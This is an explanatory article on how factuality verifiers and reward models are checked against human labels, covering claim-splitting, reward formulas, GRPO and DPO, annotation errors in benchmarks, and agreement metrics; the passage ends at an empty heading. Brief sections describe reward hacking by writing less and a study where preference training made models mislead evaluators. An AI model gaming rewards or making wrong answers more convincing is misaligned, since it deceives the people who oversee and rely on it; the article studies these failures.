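# Evaluating reward-model and verifier accuracy against human judgements of factuality

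## What are factuality verifiers and reward models, and why compare them with people?

Large language models write fluent text that contains false statements. People who want to count those statements, or train a model to make fewer of them, nearly always use software to judge the text because it costs less than human judgement. A factuality *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether a statement is correct or whether given evidence supports it. A *reward model* is a language model trained, usually on people's preferences between pairs of answers, to give a whole answer a single score. Developers use verifiers and reward models to grade finished models and to train new ones. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

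Verifiers and reward models both make mistakes, so researchers check them against people. They take a sample of statements, ask people for a verdict on each (the *human label*), and measure how often the software reaches the same verdict. Having people check everything would be simpler but too expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports paying about $4 to have one machine-written biography checked, because a biography of a hundred-odd words contained between 26 and 41 separate claims on average. Training requires far more answers. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek drew 64 answers to each question from a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions. One pass through a pool of that size would produce 9.2 million answers, and checking them at the biography rate would cost about $37 million.

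The practice grew out of question answering with sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser, collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Their best system generated 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N), and people preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which attached a verbatim quotation to each answer so that raters could mark whether the quotation supported it. Both projects graded whole answers. Min and colleagues graded individual claims, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and found that Wikipedia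 supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims about people. Their automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human figure for each of three models, but only when the best variant was chosen for each model. These figures all describe systems from 2021 to 2023.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ada Verhoeven, a fictional botanist, and the model replies: "Ada Verhoeven was a Dutch botanist, born in Leiden in 1902. She received the Brandt Medal in 1951."

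A language model first splits the reply into *claims*, statements small enough to check one at a time. The five claims here are that she was Dutch, that she was a botanist, that she was born in Leiden, that she was born in 1902, and that she received the medal in 1951. Splitting can go wrong. "She received the Brandt Medal" can't be checked on its own until a name replaces the pronoun, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticised FActScore's splitter for leaving pronouns in place. They also found that another tool, SAFE, cut one phrase about a museum called Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", and counted each towards the score. Their own splitter skips opinions, advice and fiction, and extracts only claims that describe an event or a state in the real world.

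Next comes retrieval. FActScore's checker looks for passages in Wikipedia. VeriScore's sends each claim to Google Search as a query and keeps up to ten results, in the form of titles, snippets and links. A verifier then receives the claim together with the evidence and returns a verdict. For the Verhoeven answer, suppose that the search turns up one encyclopaedia entry and nothing else:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict | In reality |
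|---|---|---|---|
| She was Dutch | Entry: Dutch | Supported | True |
| She was a botanist | Entry: botanist | Supported | True |
| She was born in Leiden | Entry: Leiden | Supported | False; the entry is wrong |
| She was born in 1902 | Entry: 1904 | Unsupported (contradicted) | False |
| She received the medal in 1951 | None | Unsupported (not found) | True |

The simplest way to combine these verdicts into one number is *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, which here is 3/5, or 0.6. Min and colleagues average this over the questions a model answers. They assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Precision does not measure omissions, so a model that replied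 only "Ada Verhoeven was Dutch" would score 1.0.

That gap matters once the number becomes a training target, because a policy can then raise its score by writing less (one form of *reward hacking*, a higher reward without any improvement in what the reward was meant to measure). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore add two terms. With F supported claims out of T in total, their reward is

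F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0)

where λ and μ are weights. The first term is precision, slightly smoothed so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero; the Verhoeven answer gets 3/6. The second pays for detail and the third for relevance and general quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, went the other way and gave no partial credit at all. Their reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Under that rule the Verhoeven answer earns 0 on account of the birth year. Change 1902 to 1904 and it earns 1, although nobody has found the medal, whereas its precision rises only from 0.6 to 0.8. So the choice of formula can matter as much as the quality of the individual verdicts.

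### Truth and support

A verifier has no access to the last column of the table. It checks whether a piece of text *supports* a claim, and a text can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

Two careful readers can usually agree on whether a fixed text supports a claim. This is why Min and colleagues define their score relative to a source the user trusts and make no claim about truth in general. Support from search results is a looser standard, since it also depends on the query, the ranking and what is on the web that day. Under that standard, a negative verdict is often weak evidence that the claim is false. When annotators working with Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, they marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. The researchers then merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported", which would also include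 the claim about Verhoeven's medal. Inconclusive claims in that category outnumber contradicted ones by fifteen to one.

GopherCite showed the opposite failure, a supported falsehood. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues also tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but when they judged the same answers against the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect replies, only 22.2% were truthful and informative. This was partly because the model had to quote a source. No web page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, so the model would have had nothing to quote for a true answer.

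Researchers accept this limitation because it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues argue that arbitrary claims can be technical, vague or subjective, whereas it is possible to write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with its sources, and raters who follow one agree more often. They also warn that the procedure encourages models to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the wider evidence. A verifier that matches human labels of support perfectly will therefore accept any false claim that its source supports.

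### Three kinds of judge

The judges in this field differ mainly in the information they are given. A *claim verifier* receives evidence and needs no answer key, so it suits biographies and long explanations, where nobody can list every acceptable answer beforehand. FActScore prompts a language model with the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the verdict is the word to which the model assigns the higher probability. The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues compares the whole answer with the documents at once instead of splitting it into claims, which saves a good deal of computing.

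When a question has one known answer, a judge can compare the policy's answer with that *reference answer*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward in the usual way, as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. This method is routine in mathematics and also works for short factual questions, such as where Verhoeven was born. For these factual questions, the judge may have a third option for answers that decline to guess. The method can fail if the reference answer is wrong or out of date, or if the judge doesn't recognise a correct answer in different words.

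A *preference reward model* needs neither evidence nor a key. People see two answers to the same question and choose one, and the developers fit a scoring model that makes those choices probable. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Only differences count here: adding ten points to every answer to a question would change no prediction. What the score measures depends on what people had in mind when they chose. The raters for WebGPT weighed factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness and expressed all of it in a single preference. In one of GopherCite's evaluations, Menick and colleagues noticed that raters often went by an answer's structure rather than its content. Such a reward model may track factuality well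 or badly, and its score alone gives no way to tell which.

### From scores to a changed model

There are two common ways to turn a judge's output into training. In *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, the developers prepare a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For every pair the method asks how much more probable the policy now makes the preferred answer than the starting model did, asks the same about the rejected answer, and adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the two. In symbols, it minimises

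−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the policy and the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the policy may drift. The pairs need not come from people. For their DPO baseline, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, ran VeriScore on each, and chose the pair with the widest gap in precision, on condition that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. That left 3,700 pairs. After this the verifier's work is over, and any mistakes it made are frozen into the pairs.

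*On-policy* reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training. The policy writes new answers, the judge scores them, the training algorithm updates the policy, and the updated policy writes the next answers. The judge therefore has to be fast. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to cut that to below five seconds before they could use it this way. The judge also has to score answers that weren't available when its developers tested it. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier addressed this with a variant that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest output.

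The algorithm in most of this work is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which comes from the same paper. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO dispenses with that model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. Each answer receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

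Suppose the policy writes four biographies of Verhoeven and the reward is plain factual precision. Answer A is the biography in the table above. The four rewards have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.224.

| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

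(Some programs divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which shrinks these advantages to ±0.39 and ±1.16; *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.) The update makes the wording of B and D more probable and that of A and C less probable. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference model limit the changes.

Training makes answer A less probable even though most of its claims were supported. If the other answers in its group had scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same text would have had an advantage of +1.41. The advantage also applies equally to every word of an answer, so B's unsupported claim becomes more probable along with its four supported ones. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the judge's scores on that question.

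Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when rewards vary little. Rewards of 0.69, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.73 produce exactly the advantages in the table, though the answers are nearly equal and, at a hundred claims each, a few wrong verdicts could reverse their order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on questions with little variation as a bias. It adds that removing the division also has a drawback, because questions on which the policy rarely succeeds then count for less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues omit the division and use only the difference from the mean.

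### Two questions

Testing whether any such judge agrees with people requires a fixed set of answers, human labels for them, and a measure of agreement. To test whether training on the judge makes a model more factual, researchers have to train a model and then evaluate it without relying on the same judge.

A reward model's accuracy on a labelled test set may not show how well it will train a policy, although the test is far cheaper than a training run. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the correct order. They prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives almost equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They also point out that benchmarks often contain answers from other sources, while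 training uses only the policy's own answers, so accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading about accuracy in training.

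## How reliable are the human labels?

Researchers who compare a verifier with people usually count every disagreement as the verifier's mistake. That is fair only if the human labels are right. Annotators make mistakes, and the final labels also depend on what evidence annotators can consult, which options they are given and how the researchers settle disputes.

### How annotators arrive at a label

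For FActScore, Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour. One group corrected the list of claims that a language model had drawn from each biography. A second group checked each claim against English Wikipedia alone and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two freelancers labelled the same claims in 10% of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. The researchers later rechecked 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported" and judged three of the labels wrong. One of these claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's Wikipedia page mentions this, but Arbore's own page does not.

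Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, controlled more of these choices. They labelled 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators read the question and the full answer, then up to ten web pages per claim. The researchers had collected these pages beforehand from an approved list of 1,397 domains. The list excludes two fact-checking sites, where annotators might have found a ready-made verdict. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the passage they relied on. Each label is dated because 46% of the questions have answers that can change.

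If one annotator found a passage that settled a claim and the other two found nothing, the first annotator's verdict stood. If annotators split between supported and refuted, the majority won. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Preferring the person who found evidence is reasonable, but it means that one misread passage can decide a label. To check the labels, Niwa and colleagues gave 50 claims and the original passages to two new annotators, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. The new annotators didn't have to search, so this check measures how consistently people read evidence, not how well they find it. Finding evidence is often harder. The annotators could not decide 559 of the 1,913 claims, although all but two claims had at least one page to consult. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, roughly 50 to 75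 times the rate for FActScore's biographies.

Some faults arise when claims are extracted, before annotators label them. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, Google DeepMind's automatic fact-checker, had extracted from model answers. They found 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition from the original sentence. An annotator can label such a claim correctly and still misjudge the answer it came from.

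Annotators agree most often about short answers. In *SAGE* (2025), annotators agreed on 97% to 98.3% of short answers to questions from two standard question sets. Annotators agree much less often when the document is long or technical and a good verifier has already disagreed with an earlier annotator about the claim.

### Mistakes in fourteen benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases in 14 published benchmarks on subjects from news summaries to medicine and law. Each example pairs a document with a claim, and the human label states whether the document supports the claim. They first used a language model to discard claims that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where the reader can't tell what "this" is. This removed about 42% of the examples. They also dropped claims that copied the document almost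 word for word and balanced the number of examples with each label, which left 1,749 examples.

Inspecting an example took about four minutes, so people read only examples selected by models. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the human label. Three more automatic judges then checked whether the explanations covered every part of the claim, led to the stated verdict and were sound at each step, with one judge for each test. Explanations for 344 examples passed all three tests. Five of the authors inspected these by hand, with two people assigned to each example. They saw the document, the claim and the model's explanation, and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

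In 117 cases, both annotators found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, and concluded that the original label was wrong. In another 68, both found the reasoning incorrect, again with nothing debatable, and concluded that the model was wrong. They classed the other 159 as ambiguous. They agreed in only 52.4% of cases in the first round, and reviewed their disagreements in a second round to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. The procedure had selected these examples for being contentious, so the low figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary ones.

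Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What makes the verdict debatable |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or indirect, for instance because it never gives the full name that appears in the claim |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The wording has more than one reasonable reading |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The verdict needs a fact from outside the document, such as that H₂O is water |
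| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on rounding, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim 1000 |

Judging one example about football required knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. An annotator who doesn't know this may reasonably reject a claim that a model with this information will accept.

The researchers then corrected the 117 labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored nine verifiers before and after. They left out the four models that had helped with the selection. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on supported and on unsupported claims. These were the top five before cleaning:

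| Verifier | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1-distilled | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify claims, led OpenAI's o1 by 0.7 points on the original labels but trailed it by 4.2 points on the cleaned ones. A developer who chose a verifier based on the original ranking might have chosen a different one using the cleaned labels.

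How much to trust the new ranking depends on how the researchers found the bad labels. Nobody reviewed a wrong label if all four models made the same mistake. Every correction therefore moved a label towards a verdict that at least one of the four had given, and the annotators had read the argument for that verdict before deciding. This would raise the scores of verifiers that reason like the four models even if the new labels were no better than the old. The cleaning raised MiniCheck's score by 7.8 points and o1's by 12.7, which fits this explanation but fits equally well with the researchers' view that o1 is the better verifier and bad labels had hidden it. The annotators did not simply go along with the models, since they rejected 68 explanations. Being related to one of the four models does not explain the pattern either. Qwen2.5 32B gained 12.3 points although none of the four is a Qwen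 model, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of one of them, gained only 8.2. Settling the question would require someone to inspect a random sample, including examples where the models and label agree, without seeing any model's argument.

Selection has an even stronger effect on the scores for the ambiguous examples. Measured against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 on these, far worse than coin-flipping, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These examples were in the set because a strong model's verdict had contradicted the label, so another strong model was likely to do badly. The low scores are therefore weak evidence for Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks follow different conventions in borderline cases. Comparing the models' verdicts with each other gives better evidence of real ambiguity, because it doesn't involve the human labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and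 o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the cleaned examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

About 16% of the 1,749 examples have wrong or ambiguous labels. The researchers warn against applying that rate to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and did not inspect all of it.

### Experts and hidden answers

Nobody in that study knew the right answers in advance. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DeepFact* by hiding claims with known answers among those they gave to experts. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long syntheses of scientific literature that AI agents write. The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory who had published on the topics concerned. They had written the research questions themselves and chose the reports they felt most confident about checking. Full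 payment depended on passing the hidden test, as the researchers told them.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were genuine sentences from a report in which the researchers had planted an error, for instance by misattributing a citation, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source did support. Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%) and reported high confidence in their verdicts. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the experts' 56 mistakes can have been about supported claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

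The experts' labels for ordinary claims were probably more accurate than this. Only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported according to the final labels, so an expert inclined to accept claims would have been right more often. Planted errors may also be harder to spot than errors models make unprompted, although the researchers based them on failures they had seen in real reports.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts revise their labels in three rounds. In each round an AI agent checked the same claims, and where its verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the agent's evidence with the existing case and kept whichever was stronger. The experts weren't told how good the agents were, only that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes. The agents became stronger from round to round, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%,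 then 90.9%. The percentages that the researchers give for individual outcomes convert to these counts for the first round:

| Expert at first | Agent | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts adopted the agent's correct verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and it was right. When both were wrong, no label changed. The procedure sends only disagreements to an expert, so, like the cleaning of the 14 benchmarks, it can't find mistakes that people and software share. A stronger agent will share fewer of them, which is presumably why later rounds found more. Some of the improvement could also come from experts reconsidering claims they had already seen. The last row suggests that reconsidering alone achieved little, though an expert had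 no particular reason to reopen a label that the agent had confirmed.

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that adding more experts helped less than expected. A second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers also caution that repeatedly revising labels with agents can fit a benchmark to the reasoning style of the agents that challenge it, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. This concern applies to their own results, because DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that scored best on the finished benchmark, also supplied the challenges in the second and third rounds.

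### When the verifier and the people disagree

A cheaper way to test the labels is to ask somebody else who is right when a verifier and its annotators disagree. Google DeepMind did this for SAFE in 2024, with labels from crowd workers on about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched the human label 72% of the time, and in a sample of 100 disagreements SAFE was right in 76. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 84%. If both sides were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been correct on about 93% of all claims and the crowd workers on 79% at most. That assumption is generous to both, since the sample contained only disagreements and so couldn't reveal errors they shared.

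DeepMind described this performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims made for AI, objected that the word might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and VentureBeat added that a fair test would need professional fact-checkers. But Nieman Lab (2020) described a study of 207 news articles in which the average rating of ten politically balanced laypeople agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. However, averaging ten ratings cancels many individual mistakes that would remain in a label based on only one or two people's ratings.

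The comparison also assumes that both sides consulted the same evidence. If annotators may use only Wikipedia, as in FActScore, they should reject a true claim found only in a newspaper, even though a verifier with Google Search would be right to accept it. A later judge with access to the whole web would side with the verifier, although the annotators had followed their instructions. Web search can also mislead a verifier. In one case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations, an error a professional fact-checker would be unlikely to make.

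OpenAI relied on a similar argument for the model it uses to grade factuality in ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people independently assessed claims the grader had extracted, and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. On that basis, OpenAI used the grader to report that the share of claims containing errors was 26% smaller for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. The system card doesn't give the number of claims or disagreements, or identify the inspectors. The inspection is therefore weaker evidence than SAFE's 76 out of 100 and, like SAFE's, covers only disagreements.

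Huang and colleagues published more detail when they ran DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks and re-examined cases where its verdict differed from the label:

| Benchmark | Disagreements | What re-examination found |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 of 188 | In 12, the benchmark's own evidence did not back its label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and sided with the label in 6 and the agent in 4 |
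| ExpertQA | 90 of 200 | 14 were not checkable. In a sample of 30 from the rest, experts sided with the agent in 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 36 of 200 | The researchers attributed 32 to annotation noise |

Some of the original labels are hard to defend. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The supporting study found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but carriers of a rare variant had roughly double the odds of the disease. Factcheck-Bench labels as false the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s, though this is largely a matter of opinion.

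The agent's advantage is largest on the datasets where the evidence for it is weakest. ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench store no reasons for their labels, so the original annotators' reasoning could not be considered, and the experts who re-examined ExpertQA could use language models, which may make the same mistakes as the agent. On SciFact, where every label comes with evidence, the experts who could reach a decision preferred the original label slightly more often. The researchers nevertheless estimate the agent's accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. They reach this figure by counting all 12 poorly evidenced labels in the agent's favour, although weak evidence for one verdict does not make the opposite verdict correct.

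### Mistakes that people miss

In all these comparisons, people missed errors in text that read well, and they miss more when they are in a hurry. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's interview with a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models through a contractor. Her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. At the density of FActScore's biographies, 500 words contain well over a hundred claims, which leaves her seven or eight seconds for each. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, checking each example took four minutes with the document already provided.

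Raters who can't check every claim have to rely on other cues, such as an answer's structure, as GopherCite's raters often did. That leaves room for reward hacking when a model is trained on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and compared models before and after training on human preferences. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, the training made their wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. However, neither task involved checking claims against the web, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

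*DeepFact* offers some evidence that better working conditions make human labels more reliable. In the first audit round, an agent that was wrong persuaded the experts, with a written argument, to abandon a correct verdict on 4 of 23 claims. The experts had time, knew the subject, could compare two competing explanations, and knew that either might be wrong. Few annotators have all of these advantages, and a rater who sees a single fluent answer has no opposing argument to compare it with.

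If annotators miss errors mainly in well-written text, their mistakes will not cancel out across a large test set. When they label a plausible falsehood as true, a verifier that rejects it is scored as producing a false negative, while one that accepts it is scored as correct.

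## How is agreement between a verifier and human labels calculated?

Measures of agreement start from four counts over a set of claims that people have labelled. If we treat those labels as correct for now, the verifier can accept a true claim (a true positive, TP) or reject it (a false negative, FN), and it can accept a false claim (a false positive, FP) or reject it (a true negative, TN). Some papers on hallucinations and policy violations use the opposite convention, so that a "positive" is a hallucination or violation that the software has caught.

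Suppose there are 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. Verifier 1 accepts 85% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Verifier 2 accepts 97% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. For comparison, a third program accepts every claim.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 680 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Verifier 2 | 776 | 24 | 120 | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

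### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the label. *Recall* and *precision* are calculated separately for each label. Recall on false claims is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, while the precision of its rejections is the share of rejected claims that are false. Both measure the verifier, unlike factual precision, which measures an answer. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label, so it is low if either is low. *Macro F1* is the average of the two labels' F1 scores.

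*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the verifier's recall on true claims and its recall on false claims. *Youden's J*, which dates from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests, is the sum of those two recalls minus 1. J therefore equals the share of true claims the verifier accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects accuracy for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of verdicts. Verifier 1 accepts 72% of the claims and 80% are labelled true, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.632. With an accuracy of 0.84, its kappa is (0.84 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) = 0.57.

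| Measure | Formula | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all claims | 0.84 | 0.856 | 0.80 |
| Recall on true claims | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Recall on false claims | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Precision of acceptances | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Precision of rejections | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.57 | 0.77 | undefined |
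| F1 on true claims | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.889 |
| F1 on false claims | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the two recalls | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | sum of the two recalls − 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0 |

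Verifier 2 has the higher accuracy even though it accepts 120 of the 200 false claims. True claims are four times as common as false ones, so it gains more by accepting 96 more true claims than Verifier 1 than it loses by accepting 80 more false ones. Verifier 1 scores higher on kappa, J, balanced accuracy and macro F1. The program that accepts everything scores 0 on kappa and J, but its accuracy is 0.80 and its F1 on true claims is almost the same as Verifier 1's.

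Many verifiers produce a score first, and the developer picks the threshold above which a claim passes. *ROC AUC* measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

AUC = (pairs in which the true claim scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one true and one false claim

If two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall on true claims against the false-positive rate at every threshold. J at a given threshold is the height of that curve above the diagonal that random guessing would produce. A verifier can have a high AUC and still give poor verdicts if its developer chose a bad threshold. If a verifier returns only verdicts,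 its AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

### Comparing models with an imperfect verifier

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J when the purpose of a judge is to compare models. If a share x of a policy's claims is true, the verifier will accept

observed rate = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR is the share of true claims it accepts and FPR the share of false claims it accepts. Subtract the observed rates of two policies and the constant part drops out:

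observed difference = (TPR − FPR) · true difference = J · true difference

Suppose 80% of one policy's claims are true and 85% of another's. Verifier 1 reports 72% and 75.25%, a gap of 3.25 points, while Verifier 2 reports a gap of 1.85 points. Verifier 2's figures vary less from sample to sample because they are closer to 100%, so its disadvantage is smaller than the gaps suggest. It would still need over a third more claims than Verifier 1 to show the difference as clearly.

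Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order as J. They simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew each judge's two error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Developers usually choose between judges that are much more alike, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller or larger in practice.

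None of this makes accuracy a bad measure for every purpose. A person who will apply the verifier to this same mix of claims, and for whom both kinds of mistake cost the same, should prefer Verifier 2, which makes 144 mistakes to Verifier 1's 160. The trouble is that accuracy changes when the mix does. So does kappa, though people often report it as if it corrected for the mix. Here are the same two verifiers on claims of which 50%, 80% and 95% are true:

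| Share of claims that are true | Accuracy: Verifier 1 / 2 | Kappa: Verifier 1 / 2 | J: Verifier 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.37 |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, kappa and J are identical. When 95% of claims are true, the order of the two verifiers on kappa is reversed, although neither verifier has changed. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare.

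The same reversal appears in an example that Collot and colleagues take from work at Meta, where two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, and also on kappa as calculated from the published counts (0.42 against 0.38). But Judge A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

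### Samples balanced by verdict

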